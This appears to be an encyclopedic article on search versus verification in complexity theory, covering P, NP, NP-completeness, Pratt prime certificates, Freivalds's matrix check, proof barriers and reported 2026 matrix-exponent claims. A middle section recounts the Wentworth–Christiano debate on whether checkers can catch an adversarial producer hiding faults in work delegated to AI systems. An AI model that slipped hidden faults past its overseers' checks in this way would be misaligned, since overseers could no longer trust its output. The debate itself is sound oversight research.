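# Search versus verification in computational complexity theory

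## Finding, checking and polynomial time

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that need grows with the problem's size. One of its central concerns is the everyday observation that people can often check an answer with far less work than it took to find it. For example, a finished Sudoku grid can be checked against the rules in a minute, even if it took an evening to fill in. Complexity theory states this observation precisely in definitions and theorems, which include conditions that the everyday version leaves out. These conditions matter to anyone who wants to rely on answers they could not have produced themselves, including answers from machine-learning systems.

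### A formula with three variables

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of puzzles, each called an instance. For example, Sudoku for grids of every size is a problem, and a particular grid is an instance. A relation R(x, y) holds when y is a correct answer to the instance x. Every relation defines a search problem: given x, find a y for which R(x, y) holds, or report that none exists. The answer to a decision problem is only yes or no, and the question is usually whether any such y exists.

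The standard example comes from logic. Each variable is either true or false, written 1 or 0. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and holds when at least one of its parts is true. An assignment gives every variable a value, and satisfies a formula when all the formula's clauses hold. If every clause has three parts, the task of finding a satisfying assignment is called 3-SAT. The formula F below has three variables and six clauses.

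| Clause of F | The only assignment (x1 x2 x3) that breaks it |
|---|---|
| x1 or x2 or x3 | 000 |
| x1 or x2 or not x3 | 001 |
| x1 or not x2 or x3 | 010 |
| not x1 or x2 or x3 | 100 |
| not x1 or not x2 or x3 | 110 |
| not x1 or not x2 or not x3 | 111 |

Here the instance x is F itself, y is a string of three bits, and R(F, y) holds when y satisfies all six clauses. Checking the string 101 means going down the list and looking up the parts of each clause until a true part is found. Six clauses with three parts each need at most 18 look-ups, and 101 needs ten. Finding a satisfying assignment from scratch can be done with the right-hand column. Each clause mentions all three variables, so it fails under exactly one of the eight assignments, and crossing off those six leaves 011 and 101 as the only assignments that satisfy F. Either is a correct output for the search problem, and the answer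 to the decision problem is yes.

With eight candidates, the difference between finding and checking is too small to notice. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, checking an assignment takes at most 1,290 look-ups, which a computer can do almost instantly. But there are 2^100 assignments, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a machine that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments. Good programs don't need to try every assignment, because they can rule out enormous blocks at once, and they usually solve a formula of this size easily. The difficulty of the search therefore has to be judged by how the best algorithm's running time grows with the size of the instance, rather than by the number of assignments.

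### P, NP and coNP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n^2 or 5n^3 for an input of n symbols. The length is the number of symbols needed to write the instance down. Going through every assignment to n variables takes at least 2^n steps in the worst case, which is exponential growth. Testing whether a 200-digit number is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root can take some 10^100 divisions, although the input has length only 200, so this method does not run in polynomial time.

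P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have certificates, a certificate being a string of polynomial length with which a program can confirm the yes in polynomial time. In symbols, a decision problem is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a relation R, itself computable in polynomial time, such that

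the answer for x is yes exactly when R(x, y) holds for some y of length at most p(|x|),

where |x| is the length of x. "Exactly when" puts two demands on the check. If the answer is yes, at least one string has to pass. If the answer is no, every string has to fail, however cleverly somebody chose it.

Both 101 and 011 are certificates that F has a satisfying assignment. The string 000 fails the check, but that alone does not settle the question, because another string might pass. The definition requires only that a certificate exist and puts no limit on how hard it is to find. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". The name comes from an equivalent definition that uses an imaginary machine that can guess. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can solve it in polynomial time and ignore the certificate. It is still unknown whether every problem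 in NP is also in P, which would make P equal to NP.

The class coNP contains the decision problems whose no answers have certificates. One example is "Does every assignment satisfy this formula?" For F the answer is no, and the assignment 000 proves it in three look-ups. By contrast, the obvious evidence that a formula has no satisfying assignment is the complete list of failed assignments, and nobody knows whether a short certificate can always replace that list.

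### Reductions and NP-completeness

A reduction translates one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. In the simplest kind, a polynomial-time program turns each instance of the first problem into an instance of the second with the same yes-or-no answer.

Taking F as an example, we draw a point for each of its 18 clause parts. We draw a line between two points if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x1 and "not x1" would. Six points with a line between every two of them are called a clique of six. The assignment 101 gives such a clique, made up of x1 from the first three clauses, x3 from the next two and "not x2" from the last. All six parts are true under 101, so no two contradict each other. Conversely, any clique of six must have one point in each clause, because no line joins two points from the same clause, and making all six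 parts true satisfies F. The same method works for every 3-SAT formula, with the number of clauses in place of six, so a fast program for finding cliques would give a fast program for 3-SAT.

*The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, using essentially the following construction. The run of a checking program is written as a formula. If the program takes at most T steps, it touches at most T cells of memory. The formula has a variable for each statement of the form "cell s holds symbol i at step t", and similar variables for the program's internal state and the cell it is reading. Its clauses require that each cell holds one symbol at a time, the memory starts with the instance x in it, every step follows the program's rules, and the run ends in acceptance. The cells for the certificate are left free. A satisfying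 assignment is then a full record of an accepting run, including the certificate, so one exists exactly when the answer for x is yes. The translation is fast because the formula's size is polynomial in T.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability, 3-SAT and the clique problem are all NP-complete, by the chain of reductions above. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP. Cook's theorems are evidence that satisfiability is hard, since so many apparently difficult problems reduce to it. But he gave no lower bound on the time it takes, and he wrote that proving one beyond polynomial time would be a major breakthrough.

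### The early history

The logician Kurt Gödel raised this question before its current vocabulary existed, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956. He described a machine that takes a logical formula and a number n and determines whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best such machine. If the number grew only like kn or kn^2, for some constant k, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One would pick n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further. Gödel thought such slow growth entirely possible, but most complexity theorists today expect the opposite. The letter came to light only around 1989. According to Urquhart (2010),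 in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

Gödel had also asked how far one can improve on brute-force trial in general, and he mentioned testing whether a number is prime. Johnson (2012) recounts in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* that primality testing stayed an open case until 2002, when Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test. Johnson also describes how the mathematician John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency about ciphers in 1955. Nash observed that a few messages and their encrypted versions may be enough to determine the key, but that the key may still be hard to find. He conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers the time to find the key grows exponentially with its length, and he did not expect anyone to prove this.

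Jack Edmonds made the growth of running time a criterion for judging algorithms. *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (Edmonds, 1965) gave an algorithm for maximum matching, the problem of pairing off as many points of a graph as possible along its lines. The difficulty of the obvious method grows exponentially with the size of the graph, whereas the work in Edmonds's algorithm grows no faster than n^4 for n points. He proposed to call algorithms with such "algebraic" growth good. *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets* (Edmonds, 1965) separated checking from finding. It imagined a supervisor who sends an assistant to find a solution, along with information that lets the supervisor easily verify that no better solution exists. The search might take the assistant an enormous amount of work. Edmonds warned that a problem with an easy check does not necessarily have a good algorithm.

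Richard Karp knew Edmonds's work, and when Cook's paper appeared he saw at once that many familiar problems were likely to be as universal as satisfiability. In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (1972) proved this for 19 more problems by Johnson's count, including graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the search for a round trip that visits every point of a graph once. The paper seems to have been the first to use the names P and NP. In his introduction to a reprint of the paper, Karp (2010) wrote that Edmonds's emphasis on fast verification had foreshadowed Cook's definition of NP, and recalled that most of the reductions were easy to find.

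Leonid Levin, a student in Moscow, had meanwhile independently reached much the same results. Levin (1973), *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, is a two-page paper without proofs that named six problems to which every other problem of the kind reduces. ("Sequential search" is a mistranslation of *perebor*, Russian for exhaustive search, as Johnson points out.) Cook and Karp had worked with yes-or-no questions, but Levin started from a relation between instances and solutions and made the search for a solution the main problem. This is closer to most practical uses, since someone who needs a timetable gets little help from knowing only that one exists.

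### Why "polynomial" stands for "fast", and where that breaks

Polynomial time is a good place to draw the line, partly because running one polynomial-time program on the output of another still takes polynomial time. If the first takes n^2 steps and the second n^3 on an input of length n, together they take on the order of n^6 steps at most, so a chain of reductions stays polynomial. The choice of computer hardly matters, because the standard models of an ordinary computer can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. Polynomial methods also gain more from faster hardware. On a machine twice as fast, a 2^n search can handle one more variable in the same time, while an n^2 method can handle inputs about 41 per cent longer.

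Drawing the line at polynomial time is still a convention, and Edmonds called his criterion rough in practice because nobody ever meets problems of unlimited size. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but it needs 2^100 steps, about 1.27 × 10^30, on an input of length 2. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps is faster at every length from 2 up to nearly 1,000. Large constant factors can also make a polynomial algorithm impractical. One algorithm tests whether a large graph contains the structure of a fixed smaller graph in time proportional to n^2, but the constant grows so fast with the smaller graph that the method is useless in practice. Conversely, an algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case and still be useful. The simplex method for linear programming, a standard tool of industrial planning, takes exponential time on specially constructed instances but works very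 well on ordinary ones. In 1965 Edmonds listed the quality of the simplex method as an outstanding open question, and he did not want theoretical pedantry to hold back methods of that sort.

The same caveat applies to checking, since the definition of NP allows a checker that takes n^100 steps. Besides knowing that a task is in NP, anyone who has to run the check needs to know how many steps it actually takes, as with the 1,290 look-ups above.

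### What to ask about a given task

Relying on the claim for a particular task requires a check that reliably separates correct answers from incorrect ones and takes much less time than finding an answer. It helps to state the task first as a relation R(x, y), because without one there is nothing to check against. One can then compare the time the check takes with that of the best known search. The 18 look-ups for F confirm that an assignment is a solution, but showing that a solution is the best one, or that none exists, requires other evidence. NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, so it does not establish whether the instances that arise in practice are hard. Reliability also depends on the checker, which may be a fixed program with a proof that it accepts only correct answers, or a trained model with no proven bound on its errors.

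## Stating the task so that an answer can be checked

Whether an answer can be checked depends on how the task is stated and on what evidence, or certificate, comes with the answer. If the question is "Is this number composite?", a nontrivial factor is an obvious certificate for a yes answer. "Is this number prime?" also has a certificate for a yes answer, but it was not found until 1975. An answer to "Which refrigerator should I buy?" can't be checked until someone specifies what makes it correct.

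### A composite number

A whole number above 1 is composite if it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and prime otherwise. The relation R(n, y) holds when y is a pair of whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is n. For n = 91, the pair (7, 13) is a certificate, and one multiplication confirms it.

The mathematician Frank Cole presented such a certificate to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903. Pratt (1975) retells the story in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*. The number was 2^67 − 1, which has 21 digits and which mathematicians had long conjectured to be prime. Without saying a word, Cole worked out 2^67 − 1, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and arrived at the same number. Finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but multiplying them needs only 108 products of single digits. If he had only announced that the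 number was composite, the audience would have had to find its own proof.

It is also possible to prove a number composite without naming a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and x is not a multiple of p, then x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Since 2^90 leaves remainder 64 on division by 91, 91 must be composite. This proof settles the decision problem but doesn't help someone who wants the factors.

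### A certificate for a prime

The obvious evidence that a number is prime is the list of failed divisions, which is hopelessly long for a large number. Pratt found a short replacement. Suppose that somebody supplies, along with p, a number x that meets two conditions:

- x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p;
- for every prime q that divides p − 1, x^((p−1)/q) leaves a remainder other than 1.

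Then p must be prime. Let k be the smallest positive exponent for which x^k leaves remainder 1. The remainders of the powers of x repeat every k steps, so by the first condition k divides p − 1. If k were smaller than p − 1, it would divide (p−1)/q for some prime q, which the second condition rules out. So k equals p − 1, and the powers x, x^2, …, x^(p−1) leave p − 1 different remainders. None of these remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with p, because x doesn't. Only p − 1 non-zero remainders exist, so these are all the numbers from 1 to p − 1, and p is prime.

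The second condition mentions the primes that divide p − 1, and those need certificates as well. The full certificate is therefore a chain that runs down to 2, where the test is trivial: with x = 1, the power 1^1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 2. In condensed form, his certificate for 47 is:

| p | x | p − 1 | Remainders that must differ from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 2 × 23 | 5^23 leaves 46; 5^2 leaves 25 |
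| 23 | 5 | 2 × 11 | 5^11 leaves 22; 5^2 leaves 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 × 5 | 2^5 leaves 10; 2^2 leaves 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 × 2 | 2^2 leaves 4 |

In every row x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1, as the first condition requires. Without the lower rows, the check would accept some false claims. For example, someone could claim that 15 is prime, using x = 4. The power 4^14 leaves remainder 1 on division by 15. If the claimant could also pass off 14 as a prime, the only other power to test would be 4^1, which leaves 4, and 15 would pass as a prime. When 14 is correctly factored into 2 and 7, the checker also has to test 4^2 = 16, which leaves remainder 1, so the claim fails.

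Every prime p has such a certificate, and Pratt proved that about 4 log2 p lines are always enough. For a 200-digit prime, that is fewer than 2,700 lines. If the checker computes powers of x by repeated squaring, it needs at most about 6(log2 p)^2 multiplications, or about 2.65 million for a prime of that size, which a computer can do in seconds. *Pratt Certificate*, an entry in a library of machine-checked mathematics called the Archive of Formal Proofs, includes a formal proof that a number has a certificate of this kind exactly when it is prime.

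Primality is therefore in NP. It is also in coNP, because a nontrivial factor certifies that a number is not prime. Pratt took this as strong evidence that primality is not NP-complete, since an NP-complete problem in coNP would make NP and coNP equal.

A certificate may still be hard to find, because building one by Pratt's method means factoring p − 1, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers in general. Someone who receives only a 200-digit number and the claim that it is prime has a question in NP but no certificate. In 1975 there was no good way to check the claim without one. According to ACM SIGACT's *2006 Gödel Prize* citation, every polynomial-time test before August 2002 either used random choices or relied on an unproved hypothesis. The test in Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), *PRIMES is in P*, does neither and needs no certificate.

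A supplied certificate can still save work. PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality* gives the new test's original time bound an exponent of 12, which falls to 6 if certain primes are as common as expected. A 200-digit number has about 665 binary digits. 665^12 is about 7.5 × 10^33, and 665^6 is about 8.6 × 10^16. The time to check Pratt's certificate grows slightly faster than the cube of the length, and 665^3 is about 290 million. These are upper bounds without their constant factors, so they don't predict running times, but the difference is large enough that the certificate is worth asking for.

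### A refrigerator

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), discussed choosing a refrigerator in a 2024 comment under his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He wanted the one that was best for him by his own long-term values. He could not write a formula that is satisfied exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one, because neither his stated preferences nor his actual choices are the same as those values. A purported proof would not help him either, since he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. He concluded that the problem is not in NP.

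Another commenter agreed that Wentworth could not easily check the answer but disagreed about the reason. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is probably outside NP, in the loose sense that nobody expects a short certificate for the count. Yet the task is stated exactly, so a slow program can do it by trying every assignment. No program can choose the refrigerator, however long it runs, because that task has no exact statement. Choosing the refrigerator is therefore not yet a problem in the technical sense, let alone a hard one. This seems right, and it means that P and NP don't apply to the choice until somebody writes down a relation.

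Suppose the buyer does so, defining R(x, y) to hold when y is a model in the catalogue x that is at most 60 cm wide, costs at most £600 and uses at most 150 kWh of electricity a year. Checking a model now takes three comparisons, and searching a catalogue of 500 models takes at most 1,500. Both are trivial for a computer. The difficult part was deciding on the criteria, and the formal gap between finding and checking doesn't help with that.

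### Wentworth's argument and Christiano's reply

Wentworth had made the general case in an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only a claim about "problems for which verification is easy". He wrote that people who have thought a lot about P versus NP often come away with the broader belief that checking is easier than finding, and he called the narrower claim rather less impressive. The exact claim is weaker still, since P ≠ NP would mean only that some problems in NP are hard to solve.

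He then gave an example in which finding an answer is easier than checking one. A program halts if it eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that only prints "hello" will do. But no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose that some program H could. Then we could write a program D that runs H on D's own text, runs forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H's output about D is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

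These two tasks differ from the finding and checking in the definition of NP, where the solver is given an instance x and has to find a y that fits it. In the halting example, the producer can choose which program to write, while the checker has to handle every possible program. One commenter complained that "generate" had changed its meaning, from solving a given problem to making up a problem with a known solution. Another pointed out that if the decision problem is fixed and any sound form of evidence is allowed, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the evidence and run the solver. The halting example is consistent with this, since its corresponding decision problem is "Does any program halt?", and the answer is trivially yes.

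Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a checker does not have to judge every possible answer, because it may reject whatever it cannot confirm. If he is asked for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, he can make one 12 inches tall. If someone brings him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, he might ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. He would reject it and ask for another.

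Other commenters objected that only the program in hand needs checking. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not make any particular program uncheckable. For each program, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", and a one-line program can print it. That is true, but it doesn't tell anyone which answer to print. The objection also doesn't cover every case, because some individual objects are easy to make and apparently hard to check. One example from the thread is a semiprime, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but for someone who sees only the product, no known way to confirm that it is a semiprime is much easier than factoring it.

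Wentworth answered Christiano that the danger comes from an adversary. A producer who wants to mislead will look for cases that fool both the checker and the person behind it, and nobody will send those cases back because they won't look borderline. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano replied that nobody could write an error-free paper either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough for delegating work. He also thought that a fault is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, and he asked for counterexamples. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano answered that in some fields a claimed fault can be tested directly. For example, anyone who claims to have found a security hole can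 prove it by attacking the system. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise after an explanation. A third participant asked how fixing reported faults one by one could ever justify saying that none remain, and Christiano did not answer that in the thread.

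The halting example shows that checking an answer is not always easier than finding one, and that P ≠ NP would not imply that it is. It does not show how often checking is harder in the tasks people delegate. Christiano's reply shows that a checker can be useful even if it rejects many answers that have the property it checks for. For example, a checker for halting can accept only programs without loops or recursive calls. Such a program must eventually run out of instructions, so no program that runs forever can pass, however devious its author. The rule also rejects a great many programs that do halt.

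An adversary can't get a wrong answer past a rule like that, but could get one past a person who accepts programs that look as if they obviously halt, by making a program that runs forever look that way. So the disagreement is about whether a given task has a rule that never accepts a wrong answer and still accepts enough right ones to be useful. Both men cared mainly about work delegated to AI systems, and it is far from clear whether those tasks have such a rule.

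### Why producing can be easier than checking

A producer can choose objects from a family it understands, but a checker must handle any object it is given. Pratt, for example, constructed the prime p = 474,397,531 as 2 × 3 × 5 × 251^3 + 1, so he knew the factors of p − 1 without having to factor it. His certificate has 23 lines, although the general bound would allow about 115.

The same method works for 3-SAT. To make a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses that is certain to be satisfiable, we first choose a hidden assignment by tossing a coin for each variable. We then draw random clauses, each with three different variables and random negations, and discard any that the hidden assignment doesn't satisfy. On average this discards one clause in eight, so 430 clauses take about 491 draws. The formula F from the previous section could have been made this way with 101 as the hidden assignment.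 That assignment satisfies seven of the eight possible clauses on three variables, and F consists of six of them.

Complexity theorists call the result a planted instance. The producer knows that the formula has a solution without having searched for one. Someone who receives only the formula has to solve an ordinary 3-SAT problem. Its difficulty depends on how the clauses were drawn, and planting alone does not make it hard. If the hidden assignment comes with the formula, 1,290 look-ups are enough to check it.

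When a fast program uses random bits to make an object, a record of those bits can generally serve as a certificate, because anyone can use it to repeat the run and get the same object. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* observed that a checker without the record may have to try 2^N possibilities for N random bits. The record reduces this to one. The checker also needs to know that the process makes only correct objects, which for planted formulas is clear from the construction. For a semiprime, the record is the pair of primes. For a halting program, it can be the number of steps the program takes to stop. That number can be enormous even for a short program, so halting does not fit the definition of NP.

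### How to recognise a badly stated task

If two people agree on all the facts about an answer but disagree about whether it is correct, the criterion has probably not been stated. Another sign is that the person who set the task cannot describe an answer that would fail. More computing power or a better checker will not help. Somebody has to write down the relation that defines a correct answer, preferably before the answers come in, because it is tempting to choose a criterion that suits an existing answer.

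Even when the criterion is clear, checking an answer without a certificate can mean doing the work again. Wentworth's refrigerator comment gives the example of a paper that reports the role of a certain protein in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to tell whether the result is basically correct. The remedy is to ask for the evidence along with the answer, whether that is factors, an assignment or the raw data, and the request has to come early. Wentworth also imagined a product that works only if each of 100 workers has done their part correctly. If it fails and nobody tested the parts along the way, finding the fault is a large and expensive project.

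The most dangerous mistake is to choose a relation that captures only part of what is wanted, because a bad answer can then pass the check. A refrigerator that doesn't work could meet all three of the conditions above, since it uses no electricity. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes a team years to write but is quick to check. Clicking through the pages shows whether they load and whether the buttons work, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Wentworth's own example, in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, was a desk and chair that seemed fine until his neck began to hurt, and even then it took him some effort to work out why.

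A critic in the same discussion replied that hidden flaws in a chair matter little to the comparison unless building a better chair would be easier than noticing them. That is a fair point about who should build the chair, since checking can be hard and still be easier than making. But a buyer who relies on the check needs it to cover everything that matters, which can take a lot of work. Wentworth made this point about a contractor who sends back a large piece of code. Tools can prove that code meets a formal specification, but he thought writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. An easier precaution is to look for an answer that satisfies the relation but that one would still refuse, as with the dead refrigerator. Each such answer points to a missing condition, although failing to find any does not prove that the relation is complete.

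## How large the gap between finding and checking is known to be

Theorists can prove that finding takes more work than checking in a few settings, mostly ones that limit what the searcher may see or do. For problems in NP, the gap is only a conjecture. In October and November 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published several claimed proofs that bear on its size. As far as is publicly known, independent experts had not finished checking any of them by the end of November.

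### Boxes that must be opened

Suppose that one of N closed boxes, chosen at random, contains a ball. Opening a box counts as one query, so checking a suggested box takes one query. Without a suggestion, a searcher can only open one box after another. A failed query rules out only the opened box and leaves the ball equally likely to be in any of the others, so no order is better than another. The ball is equally likely to turn up on any of the N queries, so the search takes (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2 queries on average. For 2^100 boxes, one for each assignment to 100 variables, that is about 6.3 × 10^29 queries.

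A quantum computer can search with fewer queries, because one query can act on a combination of many boxes. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs about 0.785√N queries, or 8.8 × 10^14 for 2^100 boxes. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that every quantum algorithm needs at least some fixed fraction of √N queries, so quantum computers narrow the gap between finding and checking but do not close it.

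These proofs work because the searcher learns nothing about a box without opening it. An algorithm can read a formula's text, however, and this can make the search easy. If every clause has only two parts, a formula with 100 variables still has 2^100 assignments, but an algorithm can solve it in time proportional to its length. The clause "x1 or x2" means that if x1 is false, x2 must be true, and the algorithm follows chains of these forced values.

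The number of candidates therefore does not prove that 3-SAT is hard. A proof would have to rule out every fast algorithm that uses the formula's text, and theorists are far from doing that. Before 2026, they could not even rule out an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in n^2 steps on an ordinary computer with plenty of memory.

### Checking a matrix product

In matrix multiplication, the whole input is visible, and both finding and checking the product take polynomial time. Let A and B be matrices, here square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. To get the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, one multiplies each number in row i of A by the corresponding number in column j of B and adds the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the n^2 entries, or n^3 in total.

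Suppose someone claims that a matrix C equals AB. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without multiplying A by B. The checker tosses a coin n times to get a column r of zeros and ones, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and compares the last two. Each of the three products multiplies a matrix by a single column, which takes n^2 multiplications. If C is correct, A(Br) always equals Cr.

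For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their product has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 7). Suppose C has a 6 where the 7 should be.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | C passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | C passes |
| (0, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 6) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 10) | error found |

Half of the possible columns r expose the error in this example, and at least half do whenever C is wrong. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. With all the other coin tosses fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (AB − C)r in the same row as that nonzero entry, so it can't be zero in both cases. A wrong C therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent trials with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

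For n = 10,000, twenty trials of the check take 20 × 3 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^9 multiplications. The schoolbook method of finding the product takes 10^12, about 167 times as many. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.807 multiplications, or 1.7 × 10^11 at this size, which is still 28 times as many as the check. These ratios apply only to known methods of finding the product. The obvious lower limit is of order n^2, because the output has n^2 entries, and a method that reached it would almost eliminate the gap.

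### The claim that the exponent is 2.25

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest number ω for which about n^ω operations are enough when n is large. By 2024, researchers had brought the best known upper bound down to about 2.371. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 for complex numbers in a paper of 2 October 2026. On 24 November the company published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which claims that the exponent is exactly 2.25 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. (News reports disagree about the October bound. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives it as 2.371177.)

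The new part is the lower bound, under which any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) describes a proof by contradiction that starts from a different task, checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated entry. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 2.25, the circuits for that task could be smaller than a known lower bound allows.

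If the proof is right, finding a product is harder than checking one by a modest factor that grows roughly as n^(1/4). The lower bound counts only multiplications of two quantities that both depend on the matrices. One of Freivalds's trials uses n^2 of these, because multiplying by the coin tosses doesn't count, so twenty trials use 20n^2. At n = 10,000, twenty trials use 2 × 10^9 multiplications and the lower bound on finding is 5 × 10^8, so the bound doesn't establish a gap. It exceeds the count for twenty trials only when n is greater than 2.56 million.

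OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but that version covers only circuits without division. No independent review had been announced when the proof appeared, and there is reason to wait for one. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical papers in October because of a sign error. OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers".

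### Why most theorists expect P ≠ NP

In the matrix example, finding and checking can both be done in polynomial time. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish a larger gap, with some problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time but not found in polynomial time. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88 per cent of respondents expected P and NP to differ.

One reason to believe that P ≠ NP is that researchers in many fields have looked for fast algorithms for thousands of NP-complete problems without success, though a fast algorithm for any one of them would prove P = NP. Another is that P = NP would have consequences many theorists find hard to believe. A computer could find a proof of any theorem in time polynomial in the length of its shortest formal proof, as Gödel had imagined, and nearly all encryption would be insecure in principle. Neither reason comes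 close to a proof, and the first is weaker than it looks, because people have missed fast algorithms before. Strassen's method surprised experts who had assumed that multiplying n × n matrices required about n^3 operations.

### Three barriers to a proof

Theorists have also proved that several standard methods cannot settle the question. The first such barrier is called relativization. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle with which P and NP are equal, and another with which they differ. The first is so powerful that guessing a certificate adds nothing. The second is essentially the row of closed boxes. Many proofs remain valid when all programs are given access to the same oracle, whichever oracle it is. For example, the proof that no program decides halting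 still works because D can still run H and do the opposite when both have access to the oracle. A proof of this kind cannot settle P versus NP, because its conclusion would have to hold with both oracles, and the two oracles give opposite answers.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described a second barrier, natural proofs, in 1994. One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that satisfiability needs circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates larger than any polynomial. Earlier proofs about weaker circuits had mostly looked for a property of functions that meets three conditions:

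- no function with small circuits has it;
- a sizeable share of all functions have it;
- a program can test for it quickly, given the function's complete table of values.

A property like this gives a test that tells functions with small circuits apart from random ones. But most cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits look random to every test that runs that fast. If they are right, no such property exists for general circuits of polynomial size, so the sort of hardness that theorists want to prove would rule out this way of proving it.

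The third barrier, algebrization, applies to a technique that gets around the first. The technique replaces "x and y" with the product xy, and "not x" with 1 − x, which turns a formula into a polynomial that can be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. Around 1990, theorists used it to prove results that do not hold for every oracle. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that a proof of P ≠ NP needs some further idea. They allowed programs to query a polynomial that extends the oracle, and found that P and NP can still be equal or different depending on the oracle. The three barriers only rule out methods of proof, so they are not evidence that P equals NP.

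### What either answer would mean in practice

A proof that P = NP might give an algorithm too slow to use, or no explicit algorithm at all. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who thinks almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". The formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses has 1,290 clause parts. An algorithm that takes L^10 steps on a formula with L clause parts would need about 1.3 × 10^31 steps to solve it, ten times the number of assignments. An algorithm that takes L^2 steps would need under two million, and most of the advantage of checking over finding would be gone.

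Even if P ≠ NP, search could still be easy at realistic sizes. P ≠ NP would not rule out an algorithm that takes L^(log log L) steps, with logarithms to base 2. That grows faster than any polynomial, but at L = 1,290 it is about 3 × 10^10 steps, which a computer can do in a minute or so. Determining how hard a search is at a given size requires a more precise hypothesis.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

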